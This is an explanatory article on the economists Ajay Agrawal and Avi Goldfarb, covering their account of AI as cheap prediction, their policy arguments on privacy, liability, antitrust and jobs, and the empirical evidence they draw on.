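# Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb on AI policy, regulation and the pace of adoption

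## The two economists and their account of AI as cheaper prediction

Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb are economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management who write about what artificial intelligence (AI) does to firms, jobs and public policy. They do much of this work with Joshua Gans, another Rotman professor. In 2018 the three published *Prediction Machines*, a book for business readers that treats AI as a fall in the cost of a single input, prediction. They use the word in its statistical sense, to mean using available information to fill in missing information. A weather forecast is a prediction in this sense, and so is a guess at a smudged word in a letter. Their later arguments, including those in a 2019 paper on AI policy and a second book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), start from the same idea.

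### Careers, conferences and business interests

Agrawal is a professor of strategic management. In 2012 he founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a not-for-profit programme that helps science-based startups grow. It has sites in Canada, Europe and the United States, according to *Ajay Agrawal*, a profile by Genpact, a business-services company whose board he joined in 2019. Goldfarb is a professor of marketing and holds the Rotman Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare. Much of his research is in digital economics, the study of online markets. He has worked on ad targeting, crowdfunding and consumer privacy, and has testified on data privacy and competition before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, according to *Avi Goldfarb*, a profile by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. He is also the Creative Destruction Lab's chief data scientist, and Gans is its chief economist.

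They came to AI through the lab. In a 2022 Technology Policy Institute podcast, *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, Goldfarb recalled that Atomwise, a company using AI to discover drugs, came to the lab in its first year, which "just seemed crazy" at the time. More AI startups followed, a few at first and then many. The three economists had spent their careers studying the internet, and they decided that AI would be the next technology to study.

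They began by convening other economists. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American non-profit that circulates working papers and runs research meetings, held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017. In the *Introduction* to the conference volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recount inviting 30 leading economists to think back to 1995, when the internet was about to transform industries, and to map out 20 years of research on AI in the same spirit. Three AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Russ Salakhutdinov, explained what the technology could do. The conference became annual. The tenth was set for September 2026 in Toronto, with a focus on China and Catherine Tucker of MIT as a fourth organiser, according to NBER's call for papers, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Agrawal, without Goldfarb, also helped organise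 a workshop at Stanford, NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025). Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Organising these meetings gives the two men a say in which questions economists take up, but the papers other people present there are not evidence of either man's views.

Both men also have money in the industry. In *Disclosure*, a page on his own website, Agrawal reports book royalties, paid speaking and consulting, shares in technology companies and research with Google. He co-founded the robotics company Sanctuary AI and an investment firm, Intrepid Growth Partners. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money* that the firm dates from 2023, closed its first fund in September 2026 and already holds nine companies. Its investors include two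 Crown corporations (companies owned by the Canadian state). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described the fund as a way to turn the country's research strength into companies that grow globally. A year earlier, Solomon had put Agrawal on a task force on national AI strategy. A fund like this gains when firms adopt AI faster and when governments spend on it, which is relevant when Agrawal recommends either.

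In the disclosures that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb filed with an NBER working paper, Goldfarb reports no direct conflict of interest but lists many outside interests. His consulting company has worked for Meta and Microsoft, and also for the US Federal Trade Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau, which police companies like them. He was an expert witness for Epic Games, a video-game company, in its Australian cases against Google and Apple. He advises a venture capital firm, EnvisionX Capital, and has invested in several AI startups.

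### Three ideas in *Prediction Machines*

Goldfarb summarized the book in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a 2026 episode of a podcast on the economics of AI. The argument starts with machine learning, the branch of computational statistics behind recent AI, which has made prediction better, faster and cheaper. People use more of a thing when its price falls. So lenders, who had always needed to guess which borrowers would repay, turned to machine learning for better guesses, and insurers did the same with risk.

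When prediction becomes cheap, people also find uses for it that nobody expected. Goldfarb compares this to arithmetic. Computers made arithmetic cheap, and people first used them for sums they already did, such as accounting. Later they used them for images, mail and music, which hardly anyone had thought of as arithmetic.

The remaining idea is complements, which become more valuable when something else becomes cheaper or better. When coffee gets cheaper, for example, people buy more cream and sugar. The book names two complements to machine prediction, data and judgment. The machine needs data to predict, and judgment is deciding what matters, and how much, when choosing what to do with a prediction.

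The claim about unexpected uses extends the account from loan defaults to chatbots. Goldfarb gave examples in a public talk, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Disruptive Economics of AI* (2025). A doctor making a diagnosis uses symptoms to fill in the missing cause. For a translator working from English to French, the missing information is the French words that match the meaning of the English ones. He described ChatGPT as predicting the words that would be most helpful, honest and harmless as a response to a query. An image generator asked for an astronaut on a horse in the style of Andy Warhol uses what it has learned from pictures of astronauts, horses and Warhol's work to predict what the person has in mind, rather than looking up an existing image. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) defended this reading of generative AI in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Generative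 AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb define prediction very broadly. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), which presents the formal version of the theory, they define it as the ability to use known information to generate new information. It is hard to think of a useful computer program that does not do that, so the claim that AI is prediction is unlikely to turn out false. Any real content in the theory is in its claims about what becomes valuable once prediction is cheap, especially its claim about judgment.

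### How prediction and judgment fit together

The 2019 chapter starts from the standard problem of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action $x$ from a set $X$. The payoff, $u(x,\theta)$, depends on the action and on a state of the world, $\theta$, that the decision maker does not know. A prediction is a signal, $s$, that says something about the state and so changes the probabilities from $F(\theta)$ to $F(\theta \mid s)$. The best action is the one that solves

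$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s).$$

Economists normally assume that the decision maker already knows $u$. Agrawal and his co-authors instead assume that a person has to spend time and effort working out what each action would be worth in each state, and they call this work judgment.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was legitimate, it would approve or refuse it accordingly. If it has only a probability, it also needs to know how much it would lose by paying a thief or by turning away an honest customer. Similarly, in radiology, a machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to decide how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

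A simple version of the model shows why prediction and judgment are complements. There are two possible states and two actions. The safe action always yields $S$. The risky one yields either a high amount $R$ or a low amount $r$, with $R > S > r$. Before exercising any judgment, the decision maker thinks the high payoff has the same probability in both states. As a made-up example, suppose the states are equally likely, the high payoff has a probability of one half, and $R = 10$, $S = 6$ and $r = 0$. The risky action is then worth 5 on average, so the decision maker chooses the safe action and gets 6.

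Now add a perfect prediction of the state, but no judgment. The risky action still looks worth 5 whichever state is coming, so the prediction changes nothing. Or add judgment alone, and suppose it reveals that the risky action pays 10 in one state and 0 in the other. Without knowing which state will occur, the decision maker again faces an average of 5 and plays safe. With both, the decision maker takes the risk in the good state, plays safe in the bad one, and averages 8. Neither input was worth anything alone in this case, and together they add 2. (Judgment could have paid off without prediction if it had revealed a payoff of 10 in both states.)

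Prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. When a decision involves very many possible states, how better prediction affects judgment depends heavily on whether it lets a firm automate the decision outright.

Goldfarb's own illustration, in the San Francisco talk, comes from the film *I, Robot*. A man and a girl are drowning, and a robot can reach only one of them. It predicts that the man has a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, and it saves the man. Those percentages are the prediction. The judgment is easy to miss because the robot's makers built it in beforehand: a life is a life, so the higher number wins. Suppose instead that the girl's survival counts $w$ times as much as the man's, and that whoever the robot leaves will die. Saving the man is then worth 0.45 and saving the girl $0.11w$, so the robot should save the girl if

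$$w > \frac{0.45}{0.11} \approx 4.1.$$

A better estimate of the girl's chances would change that threshold. At 20%, it would fall to 2.25. But $w$ itself can't be derived from an estimate of anyone's chances. The man in the film, a detective, objects that 11% was "more than enough", which sounds like a different kind of judgment, more a rule (save the child if there is a real chance) than a weight.

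Goldfarb concludes that people still make the decisions when machines make the predictions, sometimes long in advance and for thousands of cases at once. He applies this to chatbots, arguing that the values of the developer's leaders end up in the model, so a firm that picks a supplier also hands over some of its judgment.

### Whether machines can predict judgment too

In the book's chapter *The Value of Judgment*, the three authors wrote that only humans provide judgment, because only humans can express how much they prefer one outcome to another. An early reviewer, writing on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2019), expected their model to work well in the near term but argued that much more data and computing power would eventually allow AI to automate most judgment by predicting what a human would say.

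The authors had anticipated some of this. The next chapter of the book, *Predicting Judgment*, describes how Waymo's self-driving cars had to learn to brake gently for passengers' comfort. No programmer could write down a preference for each of the thousands of such situations, so engineers train the cars instead. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the same year, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) accepted that not all human judgment will complement AI.

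In their 2019 model, however, Agrawal and colleagues assume that working out payoffs "is not a prediction problem", on the ground that AI then had no way to infer what a person values. That was a fair simplification at the time, but it means the complementarity result is not evidence that judgment will stay human. AI companies now routinely train models to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, which is a narrow version of what the assumption rules out.

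Goldfarb took up the objection in the 2026 podcast and attributed it to the economist Andrea Prat, who had discussed the 2019 chapter. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), however, Prat takes the opposite view, that analysing big data cannot solve the judgment problem. Prat gives the example of a university, which can predict applicants' grades without learning what admitting students with high grades does for it in the long run. On the podcast, Goldfarb conceded that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment, and said that people then move up to choices it cannot yet handle. But he added that there may never be enough data of the right kind, that tastes change, and that nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, pointed out that humans can't see that either, and Goldfarb agreed.

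Goldfarb's better argument is that people leave much of what they want unsaid. He described someone who runs AI at a large healthcare organisation, hears pitches from 20 or more suppliers a week and chooses one or two. The choice depends on which decisions colleagues are willing to give up, who can block a change, and who can't block it but would be very unhappy about it. Goldfarb accepted that an AI could in principle learn all this, but he thought that was a long way off. When asked about goals in general, he said a machine would have to infer the part people leave unsaid, and he did not know whether it could.

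Most of this reply is a forecast about how hard certain predictions will remain, and such forecasts have a poor record in AI. The reply is right that, if machines exist to serve human wants, those wants will still come from humans however much AI improves. But this need not give anyone a job. A machine that could work out a manager's priorities from old emails would still depend on the manager having them, but the firm might see no reason to pay anyone to spell them out.

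The book's claim about unexpected uses arguably strengthens the objection. If cheap prediction can handle translation and drawing, which few people had seen as prediction problems, it might next handle the weighing of outcomes. Goldfarb admitted in the same interview that this claim "kind of got lost". For three or four years after publication, he said, people focused on finding prediction problems inside organisations and on the data and judgment that go with them. He now thinks the neglected claim may have been the biggest of the three, and says people no longer think about using AI by looking for prediction problems. He had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book's examples of disruption relied heavily on driving and radiology, but he said self-driving took far longer than the authors expected and there are still plenty of radiologists.

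## Theoretical arguments about policy and jobs

In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) distinguish policies that influence the diffusion of AI, meaning its spread through firms, industries and countries, from those that deal with its consequences for people. The first group includes privacy, trade and liability rules, and the second includes education, the social safety net and antitrust enforcement. They drafted the paper in May 2018 and published it in *Innovation Policy and the Economy* in 2019.

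The three treat AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, is used in many industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Apart from a short passage on machines as capable as people, they write about machine learning as it stood in 2018.

### How trade and liability rules affect the spread of AI

Machine learning needs data, so strict privacy law can put a country's firms at a disadvantage. A government that wants to lead in AI might loosen its rules, and others might follow in a race to the bottom. Drawing on work by Goldfarb and the trade economist Daniel Trefler, the three argue that such a race matters only if a country can keep some of the profits from the technology. Suppose a country lets hospitals share patient records freely, and a local firm uses them to build a better diagnostic tool. The country gets something in return for its patients'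 privacy if the firm earns high profits for years or its know-how helps other firms nearby. But if foreign firms can soon build the same tool, competition lowers the price everywhere, and the country gains no advantage over those that kept their rules.

In 2018 it was unclear whether the profits from AI would stay in the countries that developed it. China and France were investing heavily, which suggested that their governments expected them to. But thousands of people a year were learning to apply open-source code, and companies often used inventions far from where researchers had made them. A government that wrongly expected local profits might still join a race to relax privacy rules, and Agrawal, Goldfarb and their co-author thought such a race was possible given how much governments were spending. Trade agreements could prevent it by setting common privacy standards, as some already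 do for labour and the environment.

Their argument about liability concerns products that many firms make together. A self-driving car may combine sensors, software, a vehicle and a phone network from four different companies. If nobody knows in advance which company a court will blame for a crash, all four may hesitate to invest. This is a case for clear rules, which can also be strict. Evidence from earlier products is mixed on whether liability itself discourages innovation.

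Liability for bias could also slow adoption. The three cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of online advertisements for education in science and technology, which platforms showed to more men than women. Nobody had aimed the ads at men, but advertising to women cost more and the algorithm was buying the most clicks per dollar. A firm may be liable for an outcome like this, and a court can examine an algorithm more easily than a manager's reasoning. So the firm might keep a human decision maker who is just as biased, or more so.

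### Data and market power

For antitrust policy, the main question in the paper is whether the firms with the most data will dominate. In statistics, the error of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, $N$:

$$\text{error} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A firm with four times as much data as its rival therefore has half the error, and one with sixteen times as much has a quarter. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had emphasized these diminishing returns. On their own, they suggest that AI will not create much of an antitrust problem.

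But a small technical lead can be very valuable if customers all want the best product. For example, if one search engine has 21% more data than another, the square-root rule implies that its error is only about 9% lower. If most users notice and switch to it, though, it will also collect most of next year's data, and its lead will grow. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that data can have diminishing returns in accuracy but increasing returns in business value, in which case antitrust enforcement becomes more important as AI spreads. How far this happens depends on how readily customers switch for a small improvement, which can't be worked out from the square-root rule.

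They were more sceptical that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms using them. In 2018 they called this worry speculative and thought it more likely that competition authorities would use AI to catch colluding firms.

### Growth, inequality and the safety net

The three write that, to the extent that AI raises productivity, economists worry that it will spread "too slowly not too quickly". They cite Jason Furman and Austan Goolsbee, both former chairs of Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and appear to share their view. If a technology lets people produce more, every year of delay means lost output. But this is a claim about the average effect, and the three did not weigh the lost output against the harm that fast change does to the workers it displaces. In the same paper they warn that skills may not match the technology for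 some time, and that "the long run can be a very long time". Faster diffusion would give displaced workers less time to retrain.

Their main answer for these workers is education, though they are unsure what schools should teach. Judgment is one candidate and social skills are another, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told their 2017 conference that machines may become more emotionally intelligent than people. It is also unclear where the jobs will be. An industry whose productivity rises quickly tends to shrink as a share of the economy, while things that are hard to improve take up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it means many people may end up working where AI has the least impact. If the skills in demand keep changing, it may also no longer make sense to concentrate education in the first decades of life.

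The three expected AI to increase inequality. Educated people have usually been better at learning to use new technology, and if AI is a productive new kind of capital, its owners may take a larger share of income. They also considered whether AI could reduce inequality by doing highly skilled work, such as medical diagnosis, and so eroding the advantage of highly paid workers. They thought this unlikely because skilled workers had adapted before. When computers took over adding up columns of figures, accountants learned new skills that made use of the computers' arithmetic.

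Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb mostly report other economists' results on taxes and transfers. In standard models, a tax on robots reduces investment and leaves society poorer. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found exceptions, for example when governments tax something in fixed supply, such as a raw material, because the tax can't reduce the amount available. A universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, could increase inequality if it replaced benefits that now go mainly to poorer people. Goolsbee added that it might lead some low-paid people to stop working. He also doubted that it could replace the existing safety net, since rich countries would not let people who spent the money badly go hungry. Agrawal and his co-authors treat higher benefits and more progressive taxes as ordinary policies with familiar costs, and they don't recommend a particular mix.

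### Whether to steer AI towards helping workers

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) describe the effect of automating prediction on labour as ambiguous, because it depends on what happens to the decision that uses the prediction. If a bank lets fraud-detection software refuse payments by itself, a clerk who used to make that decision has less to do. A doctor who gets a better forecast of how a patient will respond still has to choose the treatment, and may choose better. We cannot tell from the theory which kind of case will be more common.

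Other economists wanted to influence the outcome. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford distinguishes automation, in which a machine does a task in a worker's place, from augmentation, in which it makes a worker more capable. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that AI researchers have aimed too much at automation, partly because of Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He argues that automation can reduce people's power as well as their pay. People can insist on a share of a firm's earnings when it needs their knowledge. Once machines can supply that knowledge, their owners decide how much to share, and everyone else can do little to change that.

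Brynjolfsson also thinks using machines to imitate human work is worth less than it seems. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but nothing like modern living standards. Firms may still automate too much, because they don't bear the costs to a displaced worker's community and because American tax law encourages automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson would correct these incentives without slowing technology down. Daron Acemoglu of MIT makes a similar case in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* (2021). He blames automation for much of the rise in American inequality and wants government to redirect AI.

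Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in *Do we want less automation?* (*Science*, 2023) that automation and augmentation are not opposites, because automating one person's task can augment someone else. Their longer paper that year, *The Turing Transformation*, gave a medical example. Diagnosis is perhaps the main skill that sets doctors apart, so a machine that diagnoses well would threaten some of the 760,000 American physicians and surgeons. But the country also has three million registered nurses, who can't make full use of their other skills because they can't diagnose. If nurses could work with the machine, their careers and perhaps their pay would improve. The three had thought a similar outcome unlikely in 2018, when they also used doctors as the example.

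They support it with a model adapted from one of Acemoglu's. Making a product takes two tasks, and each worker has two hours. Only specialists do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. A specialist who spends an hour on each makes one unit. Now a machine can do the first task at a cost of $c$ per unit, although dividing the work between machine and person loses a fraction $\beta$ of the output. Anyone can then spend both hours on the second task, and brings in

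$$2(1-\beta)(1-c)$$

after the cost of the machine. Take some made-up values: $\beta = 0.4$, $c = 0.25$, and a wage of 0.2 an hour in other work. Each worker now brings in 0.9. Before the machine, a specialist earned somewhere between 0.4 and 1, depending on bargaining, and everyone else earned 0.4 elsewhere. If there are enough non-specialists for the machine to pay off, firms compete for all the workers and each earns 0.9. A specialist who was getting the full 1 loses a little, and non-specialists more than double their pay.

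In Acemoglu's version, every worker is a specialist, so firms have nobody to promote. With the same numbers, a worker using the machine would bring in 0.9 instead of 1, so firms would not install it, though they could use the threat of installing it to hold down pay.

The optimistic result depends on people still doing the second task, whereas Brynjolfsson worries most about machines that could do both. It also depends on the machine being cheap. If the seller raised the price from 0.25 to about 0.67, workers' earnings would fall back to 0.4, the amount they could earn elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues accept that owners of AI with enough market power might take the whole gain.

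Their historical examples are a better argument against relying on the distinction between automation and augmentation. Computers and the internet mostly augmented workers by letting them do new things, but increased inequality because educated workers benefited most. Phone navigation automated the route-finding that London taxi drivers had spent years learning. Their pay fell, but many people who had never learned the streets could now drive for a living. These examples show that automation can help many workers, but not that it usually does. The three say it is an open question whether this will be the usual result with AI.

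The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Agrawal and his co-authors want governments to judge AI by how it affects workers, and Brynjolfsson accepts that officials can't sort technologies into good and bad in advance. But his complaint about tax doesn't depend on sorting technologies, and *The Turing Transformation* doesn't answer it.

Automation may reduce inequality between workers only temporarily. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers with different skills who can hand tasks to a machine. In many of their cases, inequality falls at first and then rises as the machine improves. ITIF, an American think tank, defends displacement itself in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). It attacks a report favouring AI that collaborates with workers, and argues that we should judge a technology by its effect on society,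 not just on one firm or worker.

### When automating part of a job helps the worker

In the nurse example, automation helps one person at another's expense. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), working without Agrawal, have since studied how it can help the person whose tasks it takes over. *O-Ring Automation*, their January 2026 working paper, builds on a theory that the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the jobs this theory describes, one badly done task spoils the rest, so the value of the work depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks that machines don't do.

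Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a job has two tasks and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Output is the product of the two qualities. Working alone, the worker splits the day evenly and makes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task with a quality of 0.6, the worker can spend all day on the other, and together they make 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The machine doing both tasks would make only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the firm has a good reason to keep the worker. Even a machine of quality 0.3, worse than the worker was at that task, would raise output from 0.25 to 0.3 because it frees the worker's time for the other task.

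Gans and Goldfarb use this to criticize exposure indices, which add up how many of a job's tasks AI could affect. AI could affect half the tasks in the illustration, yet the worker becomes more productive. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next.

All this fails if the worker can't use the free time. Suppose the remaining task is dealing with clients who are only available for half the day. Its quality stays at 0.5, so worker and machine together make 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than the machine makes alone. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay, Gans lists things to check before forecasting what will happen to a job, including whether "freed attention" improves the remaining work.

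Weak demand is another problem. Output per worker in the illustration rises 2.4 times, so if customers buy no more than before, just over four people can do the work of ten. The economist Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the paper, that employment grows only if sales rise proportionally more than prices fall. Imas also singles out jobs with few tasks, such as long-distance trucking, where automating driving might let a firm do without the worker.

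The worker's position can also get weaker as the machine gets better. At a quality of 0.6, the worker adds 0.24 to what the machine could make alone. At 0.9, the machine makes 0.81 alone and 0.9 with the worker, so the worker adds only 0.09. Total output is higher, but the worker contributes less of it. Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible. A reader commenting on Imas's essay told office workers more bluntly that they would become more and more valuable until suddenly they were not.

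### A model of highly capable AI

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) consider AI that could do much more than one task in a job. They take up a phrase from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects a "country of geniuses in a data center". Their paper is the first chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), an NBER volume that Agrawal edited with Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

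In the model, questions lie along a line, and everyone knows the answer to one of them. Routine workers, such as paralegals applying precedent, extrapolate from the known answer. Their answers lose value steadily with distance, $d$, and are worthless beyond a distance $q$. Geniuses work out an exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with the square of the distance. AI does the same, perhaps less efficiently. The values of their answers are

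$$V_{\text{routine}} = 1 - \frac{d}{q}, \qquad V_{\text{genius}} = 1 - \eta d^2, \qquad V_{\text{AI}} = 1 - \eta_{\text{AI}}\, d^2,$$

where $\eta$ and $\eta_{\text{AI}}$ measure how costly it is to create new knowledge, and $\eta_{\text{AI}} \geq \eta$. Human geniuses are scarce and AI is unlimited. A manager sends questions to whoever adds the most value.

At first the manager leaves routine workers where they are. AI answers the geniuses' easier questions and some that nobody could answer before, and the human geniuses move to the hardest questions. In the long run the manager also reconsiders who does the routine work, and AI takes over all of it if $\eta_{\text{AI}} \leq 1/q^2$.

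In the abstract, the three write that routine workers may lose all their work if AI's efficiency approaches that of human geniuses, but the condition in the model is easier to meet. Suppose $q = 0.4$, $\eta = 2$ and $\eta_{\text{AI}} = 6$, so that AI's cost of new knowledge is three times a human genius's. At a distance of 0.2, a routine worker's answer is worth 0.5 and AI's is worth 0.76. Since 6 is less than $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$, AI does at least as well on every question that routine workers can answer, so they have no work left. If routine workers could extrapolate a little further, to $q = 0.45$, the threshold would fall to about 4.9 and they would keep some of the work.

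The model has no wages, so it can't show what anyone would earn. It also doesn't show whether low-paid workers could keep the questions closest to the known answer, where AI's advantage is tiny. Human geniuses keep the hardest questions only because the three assume AI is never more efficient than the geniuses. If $\eta_{\text{AI}}$ fell below $\eta$, the manager would send those questions to AI as well. The three acknowledge that they model AI as an independent worker and that its most promising use may be as a tool for people, which they leave to future research.

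## Evidence from past technologies, regulation and current adoption

### Privacy law

Goldfarb measured how privacy law affects data-driven businesses well before he wrote about AI. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, studied a European directive that took effect in five countries in 2003 and 2004 and made it harder for advertisers to track people across websites. For example, it allowed web bugs (invisible one-pixel images that record what a visitor reads) only if the visitor knew about them.

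Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker had data on 9,596 banner-ad campaigns that ran in ten countries between 2001 and 2008. In each campaign, a market research company randomly showed the ad to about half of the people the advertiser was targeting. The others saw a placebo, typically an ad for a non-profit. Across all the campaigns, 3.3 million people then agreed to a survey and said how likely they were to buy the product. The difference between the two groups' answers measures the ad's effect.

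Before the law, 40.7% of Europeans who saw an ad said they were likely to buy the product, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the placebo, a gap of 3 percentage points. After the law, the gap was 0.2 points, while outside Europe it hardly changed. These raw averages compare different campaigns, so the main estimate adjusts for that and for trends elsewhere. The main estimate is that a European ad had an effect of 2.63 points without the law, and that the law reduced this by 1.71 points, or about 65%.

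Advertisers therefore lost most of an already small effect, and the survey recorded only what people said they would buy. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.1 points, and the upper end is larger than the whole effect.

The evidence that the law caused the loss is better. Ads worked as well as before on Europeans who visited sites outside Europe, and less well on non-Europeans who visited European sites, which suggests that the cause was not Europeans growing tired of banner ads. The loss was also larger on general news sites than on sites about travel or babies, where advertisers can guess what visitors want without tracking them.

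Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, similarly estimated that state laws restricting the disclosure of patient information reduced American hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by 24%. These records are more useful when neighbouring hospitals have them too, because an emergency doctor can then look up a new patient's allergies. One hospital's adoption made a neighbour about 7% more likely to adopt in states without such laws, but made almost no difference in states with them.

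The 24% estimate is harder to trust because states don't pass privacy laws at random. Miller and Tucker tried to isolate the laws that came from residents' taste for privacy, using opposition to identity cards and sign-ups to a do-not-call list. But people who dislike identity cards may also dislike electronic records, and a hospital might respond to them even without a law. Still, the laws had no detectable effect on hospital software that doesn't depend on sharing information, as we'd expect if restrictions on sharing were the cause.

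Neither study examined AI, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged when they cited this research in their paper on AI policy. The results are most relevant to AI that needs data about individuals, such as a system that predicts illness from hospital records, and less relevant to a language model that learns mostly from public text. They also leave out what people gain from privacy. Agrawal and his co-authors accept that if privacy is a fundamental right, people should be willing to give something up for it, because otherwise "there is little value in considering it a right."

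Goldfarb discusses those gains more in his later work. In *The Economics of Digital Privacy* (2023), Goldfarb and Que argue that one person's data can affect other people, for better or worse, and that this may justify targeted regulation. *Digital Hermits* (2023), by Miklós-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, models a firm that uses data from people who share everything to learn how to infer sensitive facts, such as religion, from harmless ones, such as groceries. As the firm's guesses improve, more new users share nothing and more share everything. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors in 2026 that language models would increase demand for privacy law because they make such inferences easier. He said they would also increase demand for rules that let data flow, because AI agents can do more for people with it. He did not know how these two demands would balance.

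### Liability law

Liability can discourage firms from selling risky products, but it can also create demand for safe ones. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found both effects among manufacturers. Low to moderate liability costs increased product innovation, while very high costs reduced it. At the sample average, liability raised research and development spending relative to firm size by 15%.

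Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo summarized their work on medical devices in a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. They studied state laws that cap what people can win in court for pain and suffering. Doctors in those states had less to fear from lawsuits, yet patents for medical instruments fell by about 14%. They argue that doctors had been adopting some new devices to protect themselves from lawsuits. The drop was much larger in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, than in dentistry, where they seldom do.

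Liability had the opposite effect when it reached suppliers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a surge in legal risk for companies that sold polymers to medical implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) found that lawsuits seemed to push device makers towards safer designs. Firms in the affected product categories, including those that nobody had sued, launched fewer new products but did not patent less.

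AI products can resemble the implants. A hospital's diagnostic tool may run on a general model from a company that earns little of its money from medicine. If that company could be sued over a misdiagnosis, it might stop selling to hospitals, and the toolmaker would lose an essential input. But the studies don't support a general claim that weaker liability would speed up innovation in AI, since the caps on damages slowed innovation in medical instruments.

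### Electric factories and system solutions

The historical argument for slow gains draws on the electrification of factories. A steam engine drove a whole factory through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some energy but left the layout as it was. In his talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Goldfarb cited a 1983 article by Warren Devine in the *Journal of Economic History*. Devine showed that productivity improved only when people realized that electricity could deliver power anywhere in the building. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work instead of moving the work back and forth between them. Wyonch (2026), in *From Hype to Output*, a report for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, dates electricity's invention to the 1880s and its transformation of manufacturing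 to the 1920s.

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use this history to distinguish point solutions from system solutions. A point solution replaces one step of a workflow with an AI tool and leaves the rest alone, as when a company adds AI to its existing call centre. A system solution redesigns the whole workflow around what the technology makes possible. Point solutions bring useful but small improvements, and the large gains come from system solutions, which are difficult and take time.

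Goldfarb's example of a system solution is advertising, which salespeople used to sell largely on charm. Between about 1998 and 2005, better predictions of who a user was and what they wanted led to an industry in which algorithms sell most ads. (The European directive restricted the tracking behind those predictions.)

This way of thinking came partly from criticism. Tim Bresnahan, an economist who helped develop the theory of general purpose technologies, told Goldfarb at a summer meeting that he hated the three authors' 2019 paper on automating prediction. The paper analysed AI task by task, and Bresnahan objected that meaningful change doesn't happen that way. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that the criticism led to their work on how whole systems change. He also said that in 2018 they had found only two examples of new tasks created by AI, identifying space junk and treating complex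 diseases, and that the idea was their editor's.

Bresnahan's objection still applies to some of Agrawal and Goldfarb's later work. The models of nurses using diagnostic machines and of O-ring jobs both begin with a fixed list of tasks. The case for system solutions rests mostly on history, and we remember electricity because it succeeded. In its first decades, a technology that needs time can look just like one that will never amount to much. The history of electricity in factories can therefore explain why early results are disappointing, but it doesn't show that they will improve.

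### Health care

Goldfarb thinks AI could help most in industries such as health care and education, where productivity has grown very slowly. But entrenched interests, weak competition and reasonable caution about mistakes, which helped hold back productivity in these industries, also hinder AI. In the 2025 talk, he said that regulation and people's discomfort with the technology were bigger obstacles in health care than the technology itself.

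His example was the AI scribe, software that listens while a doctor talks to a patient and drafts the medical record for the doctor to check. This saves time and lets the doctor look at the patient instead of a screen. But everything that happens in the room may go into the record, so the rules have to make clear how private that record is. If the software also suggests a diagnosis, it needs further regulatory approval. Goldfarb said the US Food and Drug Administration had made great progress on this but had not finished.

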